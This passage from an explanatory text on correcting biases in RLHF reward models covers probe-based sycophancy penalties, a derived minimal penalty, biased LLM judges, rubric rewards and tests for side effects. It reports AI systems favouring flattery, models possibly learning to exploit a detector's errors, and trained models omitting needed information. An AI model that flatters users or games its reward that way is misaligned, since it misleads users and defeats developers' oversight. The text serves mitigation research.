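In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) looked for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model using a linear probe, a simple formula that detects a property from a model's internal activity. They then lowered the reward by a penalty based on the probe's output, which made several open language models less sycophantic.

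Shapira and colleagues worked out how large such a penalty should be. They set a modest goal, that RLHF should not make a model endorse users' false beliefs more often than it did before. Among all the models that meet this goal, they looked for the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. They proved that there is exactly one, and that developers would get it by subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

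$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

As before, $k$ is the optimisation strength. $m_1$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over the base model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections.

Subtracting $\lambda$ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $m_0/m_1$. Agreeing answers and corrections then have the same average weight, so agreement is exactly as common as in the base model. Answers within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the model can still learn to prefer a clear correction to a clumsy one.

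The right penalty depends on how hard the developer plans to optimise. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. The right penalty there is 0.83 at optimisation strength 1 and 0.19 at strength 2. At strength 3 it is zero, because the few corrections that score 3 already make agreement less common.

The proof guarantees this is the smallest change that meets the goal, but under that goal a base model that agrees with half of users' mistakes can keep doing so. The penalty also requires knowing which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Shapira and colleagues point out that endorsement is often implicit and hard to tell from neutrality, and that a model may learn to exploit a detector's errors during training. A separate penalty for each prompt would require too many resources, so they also derive a single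 penalty that meets the goal on average. They left it to future work to test whether their minimal correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Replacing annotators with language models

A developer might try to avoid human bias by replacing annotators' judgments with feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, and Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this approach. An LLM judge costs very little and doesn't get tired, but it may have the same bias as people or a worse one. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing annotators with those judges would have increased the reward for flattery. Newer judges may be less biased, but a developer would have to measure that.

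Human labels can also guide the judges. Tamber and colleagues showed four recent language models the annotations and explanations that people had written about two reference messages for the same task. The judges' average agreement with each other on leaks rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71. Judges can agree and still be wrong, so the researchers also compared them with their own careful labels on 30 pairs. Agreement with those labels rose from 0.45 without annotations to 0.54 when the judges saw annotations of the other message in the pair. The human annotators' majority verdict reached 0.62.

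They then trained small open models with two different rewards. One came from a judge that saw the human annotations for each task. The other came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences and leak labels but not on their omission labels, which the researchers considered too few to learn from. The table gives the results for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

| Training | Leaks private information | Omits needed information | Does neither |
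|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge with human annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Both rewards halved the leaks, but with the trained reward model, the language model did so partly by leaving out more of what the task needed. The lack of labels for omissions is a likely cause, though the two rewards also differed in other ways. With the other two language models, omissions rose under both rewards, but much less when the judge saw the annotations. These figures came from judges that also saw human annotations, which may have favoured the reward that used such a judge.

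### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric replaces the question "which is better?" with a list of specific requirements. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes a weighted list for each prompt before any model answers it. A language model marks each requirement as met, partly met or unmet, and separately scores the whole answer out of ten. Short programs check anything countable, such as a word limit. If the three scores are weighted equally, an answer that gets 0.8 on the rubric, 0.9 overall and 0.5 on the programs' checks receives a reward of 0.73.

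On RewardBench 2, combining these scores worked better than using any of them alone:

| Source of the score | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 76.8 | 61.8 | 80.0 |
| Rubric only | 69.4 | 54.4 | 77.0 |
| Rubric and overall score | 79.7 | 68.3 | 84.7 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 79.5 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| Skywork's second-generation reward model | 84.6 | 66.2 | 84.1 |

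The full combination had the best overall result, but it was weaker on facts than a reward model trained on preferences, and the rubric alone was weakest. This makes sense, because a requirement such as "gives the correct dose" helps only if the judge knows the dose. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their programs can't verify facts and that the language models may have biases of their own. Rubrics don't replace fact-checking, but they are useful against biases such as length, since extra words that meet no requirement add nothing to the rubric score.

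In much of mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer, so a confident tone does not raise the score. Such checks are the most reliable protection against a bias towards confidently stated falsehoods, but they cover only what the program tests. A model can reach the right number and still explain it badly or flatter the user. No such program exists for most medical, historical or personal questions, so the developer still needs someone to judge those answers.

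### Checking for side effects

Testing only for leaks would have missed the rise in omissions in Tamber's experiment. Anyone correcting a bias should therefore test for the opposite fault too. For confident wording, the test should include pairs of a confident true answer and a hedged false one, as well as pairs of a hedged true answer and a confident false one. An overcorrected reward model will do well when the hedged answer is true and badly when it is false.

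The test also needs a control. A developer who flips 1,000 selected labels can flip 1,000 random ones in another copy of the dataset and train a model on each copy. If the developer adds new pairs, the control is the same number of ordinary pairs, as in He and colleagues' experiment.

A correction may also shift the reward to a related feature that nobody is testing. In LMSYS's analysis of Arena votes, lists seemed to matter much more when the regression left out length. Similarly, a reward model that can no longer reward length may reward lists more. Running WIMHF or ICAI on the reward model's choices before and after the correction could reveal this shift.

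Strong optimisation can magnify a small error left in the corrected reward, whether the correction was too weak or too strong. The developer therefore needs to test the trained language model as well as the reward model, on fact-checked questions that were not used in the correction.
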